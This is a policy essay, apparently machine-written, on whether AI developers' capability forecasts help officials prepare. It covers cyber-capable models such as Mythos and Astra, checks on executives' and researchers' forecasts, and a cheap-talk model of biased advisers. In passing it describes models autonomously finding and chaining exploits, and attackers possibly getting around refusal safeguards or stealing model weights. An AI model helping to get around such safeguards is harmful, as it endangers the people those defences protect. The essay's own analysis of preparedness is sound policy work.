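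Other parts of government moved more slowly. On 14 April, the White House budget office emailed Cabinet departments that it was preparing safeguards so that they could use Mythos. Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI* notes that the email neither promised access nor gave a date. California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, issued its bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), on 28 April, three weeks after the announcement. It gave the launch date as 14 April, a week after the actual date. According to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, Germany's federal cybersecurity office was also examining the model, and its president told a news agency that she expected upheavals in how organisations deal with software flaws.

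CISA is the clearest case of an agency that could not fully use a warning. It was among the first to hear about Mythos, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that it still had no access to the model. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director had told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios could not establish whether this had delayed CISA's access. By June access was reportedly imminent, but federal technology leaders were privately complaining that the White House cyber office had not properly briefed them on using the model, according to Defense One (2026).

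The National Security Agency (NSA), by contrast, was already using Mythos in April. Some US intelligence and defence agencies both protect American networks and break into foreign ones, and Nextgov/FCW notes that agencies are known to stockpile software flaws for later attacks. An agency that receives a secret forecast of new hacking capabilities might therefore see an opportunity for attacks and have a reason not to warn software makers. This is a strong argument for also sending these forecasts to a civilian defence agency, provided it has the staff to respond.

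Political disputes can also disrupt sharing through CAISI. Its newly appointed director lost his job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. CAISI still reached agreements in early May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

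The organisations with access to Mythos made good use of it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Volunteers who maintain software fixed a much smaller share of the flaws reported to them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had fixed 75. Counting flaws of every severity, they had fixed 97 out of 1,596, according to figures from Anthropic's website quoted by Openwall (2026).

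Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws to report. If the maintainers had made all 75 fixes in the 45 days after the announcement and continued at that pace, they would have needed about two years to fix the rest. Anthropic expected them to speed up, partly because most of the 90-day period still lay ahead. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly. The average of two weeks per fix may also be too low if it excludes flaws not yet fixed.

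The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic had a fair reason for secrecy, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Outside testing also supported the company. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model that could complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. But Schneier's objection shows how hard it is to act on a warning when only the developer has most of the evidence.

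On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos, including power, water and healthcare companies. In the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it expected many other AI companies to have equally capable models within six to 12 months. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need access to the most advanced tools to prepare.

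The forecast was about many companies, but attackers might need only one to release such a model without adequate safeguards. An official who read the forecast as at least six months' notice might therefore have had less time to prepare than expected. A separate estimate for the first company would have helped officials plan.

The US government had the power to intervene more directly. It later issued an export-control directive suspending all access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a notice from Anthropic. Such an order can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but defenders still have to repair their software.

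### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned about Astra two months after Anthropic's forecast. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a cyber tier called Critical, above the High tier. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

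On the night of 6 August, after several days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this tier. It told the public the next day and paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also promised to test the model with government agencies. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

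The administration had only just prepared a process for such cases. On 4 August it had briefed AI companies on a framework for voluntary government reviews of a model's cyber capabilities. The Center for AI Safety reports that these reviews can last up to 30 days before a model's release and that the administration did not plan to publish the details. Companies still did not know who would examine their models or what the government would consider a sufficient national risk.

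"Cannot rule out" is also hard to act on without a probability. In the payment-system example, an official would wait at 5% and prepare at 90%. OpenAI needed almost four more weeks to reach a firm conclusion.

In an open letter on 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations called on governments and technology companies to strengthen their defences. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reported on the letter a week before Astra's release. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical tier. The model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack that ran commands on the user's computer.

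OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning and two days after the confirmation. That day it also promised $1 billion in subsidised tools, training and technical support for defenders. According to Reuters' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, the programme would start with American water utilities, electricity networks, local governments, community banks and nonprofits. They would have benefited more from this help in early August.

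Twenty-seven days is about half the time defenders need to fix a typical serious flaw and get the fix installed. If someone had reported a flaw on the day of the first warning, the usual 90 days would have ended on 5 November. The government's voluntary review could have taken longer than 27 days. A small testing team could have done useful work in that time if it was already equipped and didn't still have to hire specialists.

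However, the rollout did not immediately give attackers the full capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that only a small group of testers would at first have access for advanced cybersecurity work. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, and separate software was meant to block some of the rest. These safeguards gave defenders more time, but nobody could say how much, because that depended on whether attackers would get around the safeguards, steal the model or find a rival model with weaker protection.

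If OpenAI had given officials a forecast of the next tier in February, when it released the first model it treated as High, they could have had up to six months' notice before 7 August. That would have been enough time to fix many known flaws and hire at least some specialists. The forecast would have been less certain than the August test results, but an official following the payment-system example would have started preparing once the probability passed 10%.

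## How accurate insiders' forecasts have been

Insiders have made few public capability forecasts that anyone can check. Most came from chief executives at conferences or in interviews, who rarely gave a probability or defined their terms. An official could ask for better forecasts, such as a researcher's estimate based on unpublished results. The public record is therefore an imperfect guide to what officials could learn from insiders, but little other evidence exists.

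### AI-written code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known of these forecasts on 10 March 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, he predicted that "in three to six months" the world would reach a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

Amodei did not specify whose code his forecast covered. Fortune (2025) took him to mean "all the code produced", and The Information also described it as a forecast about all code. Fortune's photo caption also presented as a firm prediction what Amodei had said "may" happen in the following year. Amodei later defended the forecast by pointing to Anthropic and some of the companies it works with, which is a much easier test to meet than all code.

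Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) checked the 90% forecast after seven months, generously reading it as a claim about Anthropic alone. Using public statements and private conversations with employees, it estimated that AI wrote about half the lines of merged code, which is code added to a shared codebase. A few teams were at around 90%, and the whole company might have been close to that if the count included every script that someone ran once, though most people would not expect it to.

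Amodei was less careful. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first answer. Redwood Research concluded that officials and others should not put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, even on simple factual questions, but that precise claims in Anthropic's system cards were more reliable because more people check them.

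In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If the share passed 90% at about that time, it took 14 months, more than twice Amodei's upper estimate. He was too early, but a forecast that the share would stay in single digits would have been much less accurate. His forecast had been saved for a year on the suspicion that it would prove laughable, but Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that he had been wrong mainly in oversimplifying.

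An official would also need to know how the share of code written by AI affects the speed of research. Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI tools wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with little value. So officials could have learned little about when to expect the next model, even from a correct forecast of this kind.

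### Targets at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), and used the same word for "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information reported the statement as a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company now calls it a goal. These words imply different probabilities, since a company may announce a goal that it has a 30% chance of reaching, whereas a prediction should be more likely than not to come true.

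On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the goal met "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In 2025, as The Decoder reported, Pachocki had described a system that would significantly accelerate human research. OpenAI believes its agents are also doing this, but acknowledges that its measurements are preliminary and that experiments per researcher rose partly because the company had more compute.

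The published evidence supports calling OpenAI's agents interns in a fairly modest sense. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had completed researchers' tasks, and excluded unclear cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and tasks of a few days are several times longer. Agents also needed more help as tasks became more complex. These results are consistent with the definition, which allows for human direction. But OpenAI chose the definition, took the measurements and announced the result, so an official could treat the forecast as probably correct and still want an outside evaluator to repeat the test.

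OpenAI could also influence the outcome. Altman called the intern and the later researcher the "core thrust" of the company's research programme, so he was partly forecasting what his own staff would work on. Insiders have an advantage here, because an outsider could have estimated how quickly models were improving but would not have known how many people OpenAI had assigned to the project.

Developers can misjudge future progress even on projects they control. On 2 July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's employees that AI agent development over at least four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta’s AI agent progress is slower than expected*. Paul and Rozen's Reuters report, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, is based on a recording of the meeting. Meta had reorganised its AI division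 partly because of this expectation, so it had a strong reason to get the forecast right.

Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what its executives had predicted, or how confident they were. Their error may have been specific to Meta, because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. An official who heard only from Meta in July might have concluded that progress in general was disappointing.

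### Powerful AI and the biology tier

Four days before Amodei's speech, Anthropic sent the White House a written forecast of a much broader milestone. In its submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, Anthropic (2025) anticipated that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The company defined such a system by four properties:

- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.
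- It can use every digital interface available to a person who works at a computer.
- It can work on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

This is far more precise than most statements about advanced AI, except for the date. "Could emerge as soon as" gives only the earliest likely date, so a system that arrived in 2030 would not contradict it. In the same submission, Anthropic also predicted without qualification that such technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. On its website, the company told the public that it expected powerful AI to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic therefore gave officials and the public different forecasts at about the same time, and the public forecast was firmer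 and gave an earlier date.

The submission gave no probability for the date either. Amodei came closer to giving one at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he described a "country of genius remote workers" and put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". A White House official would have found this number more useful than several pages of the submission. Amodei accepted that the technology might stop improving within months and that people might then laugh at him for ten years.

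Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 has not yet been resolved. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated the forecast more precisely and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. That estimate dates from late 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured. Since then, AI has come closer to meeting some parts of the definition of powerful AI, such as the ability to work like an employee. But in August 2026, people still supervised even the 26% of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led.

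Other parts of the submission are easier to check. Anthropic projected that by 2027 developers would train a single model on networked computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts of power. It also expected "dramatic capability advancements" within two to four years, particularly in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Mythos Preview, which has advanced hacking abilities, came 13 months after the submission. The warning was correct in substance and, if anything, its timeline was too long, but "dramatic" is too vague to grade properly.

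OpenAI made a more specific forecast in February 2025, in the system card for Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. It said that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would put them in its High risk tier, and that it expected them to get there "in the near future" (quoted in Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Two models that OpenAI released in April, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach the tier. In July, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as High, as a precaution.

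So officials had about five months' notice, although OpenAI had given them no date to plan for. The company also rewrote its risk policy in April, between the warning and the outcome. Binksmith and colleagues had asked people to predict whether a model would reach the tier under its old definition, and the change made it impossible to say who was right. To grade a forecast about a risk tier, an official therefore needs to keep the definition in force on the day of the forecast.

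### A former insider's scenario

*AI 2027* is the most detailed forecast by someone who has worked at a leading developer. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a year before it appeared in April 2025, so he no longer had access to the company's unpublished results. He and Eli Lifland wrote it with three colleagues as a month-by-month story in which AI automates programming and then, during 2027, becomes superintelligent. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast at the time the team began writing, but that the team chose individually unlikely details because it wanted to think the future through.

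In early 2026, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The team had expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The team had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later put the lead at no more than two months.

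The 65% depends heavily on how the team combined its results. It averaged the predictions within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then averaged the categories. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The team preferred 65% because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute and would have dominated a simple average. One of the team's published graphs also contained an error. Progress in time horizons was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in the model the graph was supposed to show.

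The team later revised its overall estimate towards 75%. According to a reply to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, AI companies' revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading, and the worst score, for how much AI speeds up research, came mostly from a change of mind about where the scenario should have started.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's one-year transition from AI automating programming to superintelligence would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. AI Futures Project also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so it moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A government that had taken the scenario's dates literally would have prepared a year or more too early, but dismissing them would probably have led to a worse mistake about 2025.

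| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome so far | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models will cross the High biology tier "in the near future" | February 2025 | No date | OpenAI treated a model as High in July 2025 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | 6 March 2025 | No firm deadline | Open | Nobody yet; Redwood Research gave early 2027 about a 6% chance |
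| Amodei: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | 10 March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed: about 50% of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025, more than 80% in May 2026 | Redwood Research; Anthropic for the later figure |
| Amodei: AI "may" write "essentially all of the code" in twelve months | 10 March 2025 | March 2026 | Too early, though "may" makes it hard to call wrong | Daring Fireball |
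| *AI 2027* (led by a former insider) | April 2025 | End of 2027 | About 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, later revised towards 75% | AI Futures Project |
| Altman: "plausible" that OpenAI will have an intern-level research assistant | October 2025 | September 2026 | Declared met | OpenAI |
| Meta's executives: faster progress in agents (exact wording not public) | By early 2026 | Unknown | Missed | Zuckerberg |

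### How outsiders did over the same period

The closest comparison for short-range forecasts is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to predict benchmark scores, revenue and public concern about AI at the end of 2025. The group's forecast for each question was the median of the respondents' individual medians. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), the group was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern.

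On SWE-bench Verified, the group predicted 88% and the best model scored 81%. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* had predicted 87% by extrapolating from published scores. The leading companies' combined revenue was about twice what the group had expected. Planned Obsolescence's writer also overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated revenue, which she called the reverse of conventional wisdom. Outsiders were only slightly too optimistic about benchmarks, where people normally expect hype, and Epoch AI thought forecasters as a group had little reason to change their views.

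The survey also shows how quickly private results can overturn a public forecast. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems on which the previous best score was 2%. The new score was higher than the median forecast that respondents had made before the announcement for the end of 2025, a year later. Binksmith and colleagues marked the score as unconfirmed because the cost of the test was uncertain. Even so, an OpenAI employee who had seen the result in early December could have made a much better forecast than the outsiders did.

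Respondents also lacked a higher score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, that a government body had already recorded. The survey listed the best model as having solved 35% of the tasks, but the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45%. Scores on Cybench then rose faster than the group predicted.

The best source for longer-range forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the experts expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario for 2030, which most resembles the company leaders' claims, and a 28% chance to a "slow" scenario in which AI hardly improves.

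The experts' benchmark forecasts were too cautious. Their median forecast was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% expected at least 90%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in September 2026. The panel's question covered the easier tiers, so AI had almost certainly passed the median forecast four years early. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

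The company leaders therefore predicted test scores more accurately, but this does not show who is right about human-level AI. A model can solve almost every problem in a benchmark and still need frequent help with a day's research, as OpenAI's intervention figures suggest. Many of the experts may have underestimated the scores but correctly judged that high scores would have little practical effect.

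Murphy and colleagues also compared the forecasts of different kinds of expert. Industry professionals' forecasts differed little from those of academics and policy specialists, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, expected slightly less progress than the experts did. These results suggest that the heads of AI companies are unusual even within their own industry. They are weaker evidence that insiders see the future no more clearly than other experts, because the industry group was broader than the technical staff of the leading companies, and employees who answer a survey may not be free to use confidential results. The comparison also did not measure how accurate the forecasts were.

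### When people misjudge AI's effect on their own work

Insiders often support their forecasts with estimates of how much AI already helps them. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial of whether people can make such estimates accurately. The 16 programmers in the trial had contributed to large open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read) for five years on average.

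The programmers provided 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, experienced open-source developers expected AI to cut the time they needed for tasks by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. After the trial, they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

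The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their projects extremely well, so AI helped them less than it would have helped a newcomer. METR did not claim that AI slowed down most programmers, and the tools have improved greatly since. The more durable finding is the gap of about 40 percentage points between how the programmers thought AI affected their speed and what METR measured.

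METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these results unreliable because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so METR thought AI was likely saving more time than the results showed.

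The first trial changed at least one forecast. AI Futures Project explained that *AI 2027* had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025 because METR had not yet published its result. By late 2025, the team thought the speedup had only reached about the level it had originally estimated for the start of the year. An insider who overestimates today's speedup will make the same kind of error, even if they correctly judge how fast it is growing.

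### A comparison with company earnings

Economists have studied a similar question with much more data. Listed companies often forecast their own annual earnings, and outside financial analysts forecast them too. In *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012) compared the two groups' forecasts of earnings per share in the United States.

Managers forecast earnings more accurately than analysts when earnings depended on management decisions that outsiders would have found hard to predict. Examples include companies that had unusually large inventories, had spare capacity or were making a loss. A manager knows whether the company plans to close a factory or discount unsold stock. Analysts were more accurate when a company's earnings moved closely with economic growth, energy prices or other parts of the wider economy. Hutton, Lee and Shu found no evidence that analysts knew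 more than managers about the industry as a whole.

AI developers are in a similar position. OpenAI sets the date of its next training run, just as a company decides when to close a factory, and outsiders can only guess. How soon hospitals and banks will use the resulting model depends on budgets, laws and competitors, and an economist in a finance ministry may well predict that better than OpenAI can. The AI Digest survey does not entirely fit this pattern, because its respondents predicted benchmarks more accurately than revenue, though revenue depends partly on prices and products that companies plan in private.

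Company managers' forecasts are only a limited guide to AI developers' forecasts. Managers forecast earnings every year, accountants check the outcome, and investors soon notice a manager who is often wrong. An AI developer may forecast a particular risk tier only once and then decide for itself whether a model has reached it. Managers also predict a familiar quantity a few months ahead. Their record is therefore some evidence of how well developers can forecast their next model, but very little evidence of how well they can forecast an automated AI researcher.

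### The forecasts nobody sees

The public forecasts that people remember would be a biased sample even if all of them had come true. Suppose that 100 employees each make a bold prediction with a 5% chance of coming true. About five will be right, and journalists are likely to interview those five for their foresight. The other 95 may be just as skilled, but few people will remember what they predicted.

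Kokotajlo became well known partly for a 2021 blog post about what AI would look like in 2026, which he wrote before he joined OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that he "got it all right" and then listed some exceptions. He had expected US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and he had expected a wave of AI-generated propaganda that did not arrive. His later results make luck a less likely explanation. In the AI Digest survey he came 41st out of 413, and eighth among the 138 people who answered before OpenAI announced o3. Selection is still possible, because AI Futures Project published the rankings only of staff who had agreed to be named.

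Companies also choose which outcomes to publicise. OpenAI announced the success of its research intern on its own website, but the public learned of Meta's disappointment from a leaked recording. Some internal forecasts stay secret for decades, as ExxonMobil's climate projections did. Most of the forecasts that matter to officials are probably in planning documents, where researchers estimate what the next model will do before the company commits money to it. These forecasts may be much more accurate than Amodei's speech, since the company loses money if they are wrong. They may also include many embarrassing misses that nobody outside the company has heard about.

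Public criticism can make the problem worse. Redwood Research worried that its verdict on Amodei would discourage executives from making specific predictions, and promised to praise those who made meaningful ones. An official can avoid most of this bias by collecting forecasts on fixed dates, before anyone knows the outcome, so that a company cannot later point only to the forecasts that came true.

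### Accuracy at each range

Insiders' forecasts about the next model have earned some trust. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss very accurately, and its staff knew about o3 while outsiders were still making forecasts that o3 had already surpassed. But changes that Amodei and Meta's executives expected within months took longer. Officials should therefore give more weight to test scores and training plans than to an executive's summary of them. If an executive predicts a capability in six months without such evidence, an official might reasonably plan for it to arrive in six to eighteen months.

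There are too few forecasts about the next risk tier to measure how well calibrated developers are. OpenAI's biology warning and Anthropic's prediction of dramatic advances in dangerous capabilities both came true fairly quickly, but neither company gave a probability or an exact date. Both also predicted that a danger was coming, so their forecasts can't be used to estimate how often developers raise false alarms. In the payment-system example, warnings were worth acting on only if the false-alarm rate stayed below about 38%, and two cases are not enough to estimate that rate. The warnings are a good reason to start inexpensive preparations and to ask the developer for a numerical forecast.

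Nobody has a good record on broad milestones, because the important forecasts have not yet come due. Industry professionals and other experts gave similar answers, so industry experience does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later, so accuracy over one year gives officials little help in choosing between the two groups. Officials have no good reason to adopt a chief executive's date for powerful AI or, given the expert panel's errors on benchmarks, to rely on the slower forecasts.

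## How commercial interest changes what a forecast says

A developer's forecast may reach investors, job applicants and officials, all of whom can reward or punish the company for what it predicts. Some reward forecasts of greater capability or earlier dates, while others give the company a reason to predict less capability or later dates. An official who wants to adjust for a developer's commercial interest therefore has to work out whether that interest favors overstating or understating progress.

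### Reasons to forecast high

Investors in AI developers are largely paying for products that do not exist yet. In September 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put the company's recurring revenue near $70 billion a year. If both figures are right, the valuation is about 20 times annual revenue, so it depends heavily on what investors expect future models to do. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which would give many more people a financial interest in their forecasts. However, the legal risks of a share sale can make a company more cautious about what it says publicly.

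High forecasts can attract staff too, since many researchers want to work where they expect the most important advances. In July 2025, when Meta was reportedly offering some AI researchers more than $100 million, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence was "now in sight". A year later he told employees that AI agents had progressed more slowly than expected. He may have believed both statements when he made them, but a more cautious letter would probably have helped less with recruitment.

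Developers also want things from governments. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House to expect powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027. In the same submission, it recommended tighter controls on exports of AI chips and a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Export controls would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the power would help it train larger models. Both requests sound more urgent if powerful AI is two years away than if it is ten. But Anthropic gave the White House a more hedged date than it gave the public, the opposite of what one would expect from this incentive alone.

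### Reasons to forecast low or late

A reputation for dangerous capability can cost a developer sales. The US, for example, issued an export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. A developer that expects the same treatment for its next model has a reason to describe that model's abilities modestly.

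Companies' own safety policies create the same incentive, because a model that reaches a new risk tier needs more safeguards. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which METR thought understated the acceleration, may be an example. It put the speedup from AI below twofold, the level that would suggest the company had crossed its threshold for automated research. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold would have published such a figure, but so would one whose best estimate was just under two.

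A developer can also avoid a tier's requirements by changing its policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain limits. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". A company that no longer has to stop at a tier has less reason to forecast a late date for reaching it. But officials learn less from that date, because they can't tell what the company will do when it reaches the tier.

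Some developers have published warnings despite these costs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics prepared at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, quotes several from early 2025. Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model might need stronger safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It added those safeguards three months later, when it released Claude Opus 4. Google thought revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the following months could reach the company's critical level for cyberattacks but, like Anthropic, gave no numerical probability.

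### How much an interested adviser can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents a simple economic model of what a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who has an interest in the answer. It shows that such an adviser can convey something useful, but only in coarse terms. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, and the theorem still holds.

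In the standard version, the adviser knows the true state of the world, a number t between 0 and 1. The decision-maker knows only that every value of t is equally likely. The adviser sends a message, which costs nothing, and the decision-maker then chooses an action y. Their losses are

decision-maker: (y − t)²

adviser: (y − t − b)²

The decision-maker wants the action to match the state of the world, whereas the adviser always wants it to be higher by a constant b. The decision-maker knows the size of this bias. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of an adviser who always wants slightly deeper interest-rate cuts than the central bank does, though both agree that a weaker economy calls for deeper cuts.

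Suppose an official wants to know when a developer will reach its next risk tier, and any date in the next 60 months seems equally likely. The developer would like the official to plan for a date three months later than the true one, because planning brings restrictions. On a scale where 0 is today and 1 is 60 months away, this three-month difference, b, is 3/60, or 0.05.

If the official believed exact dates, the developer would add three months to the true date. The official knows about this bias and would therefore stop taking the date at face value. Exact dates therefore can't be credible, even though the two sides disagree by only three months.

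The developer can still name a range, and the official's best response is to plan for its midpoint. When the date falls on the boundary between two ranges, the developer must have no preference between naming one or the other, or it would misreport dates near the boundary. At that date, it wants the official to plan for the boundary plus b, so that point must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one before it.

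If the first range has length d, the lengths of N ranges add up to

Nd + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since d has to be positive, the number of distinguishable messages must satisfy

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b at 0.05, three messages use up 0.6 of the scale, which leaves 0.4 for the three lengths of d. So d is about 0.13, and the boundaries are at 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth message is impossible because 2N(N − 1)b would be 1.2, more than the whole scale. In months, the developer can credibly convey only "within 8 months", "in 8 to 28 months" or "later than 28 months".

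The table applies the formula to other biases. The last column shows how much the advice reduces the official's expected loss, compared with planning for the middle of the 60 months.

| Bias b | Delay the developer wants | Most messages possible | Boundaries, in months | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18 days | 7 | 1, 5, 11, 20, 31, 44 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 months | 3 | 8, 28 | 81% |
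| 0.10 | 6 months | 2 | 18 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 12 months | 2 | 6 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 15 months or more | 1 | None | 0% |

Once the developer's bias, b, reaches 0.25, the developer conveys nothing, and the official might as well ignore it. The official might also ignore a developer with a smaller bias, because a developer has no reason to say anything meaningful if the official isn't listening. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Dean (2017) notes in *Cheap Talk* that the choice of words doesn't matter, since the adviser could use the names of football teams, provided both sides knew what they stood for.

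The ranges are narrowest around the dates the developer likes least. If the developer prefers late dates, "within 8 months" gives the official an eight-month range, while "later than 28 months" leaves a range of 32 months. If the developer were seeking a subsidy and wanted the official to expect an earlier date, the latest range would be the narrowest. An official who doesn't know which way the developer is biased can't tell which messages to trust more.

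The 2025 warnings were similarly coarse. "Substantial probability" and "possible" divide the scale into a few wide ranges, as the model predicts for an adviser with a stake in the decision. But an honest company might have used the same words if it was unsure or had cautious lawyers.

### Where AI forecasts differ from the model

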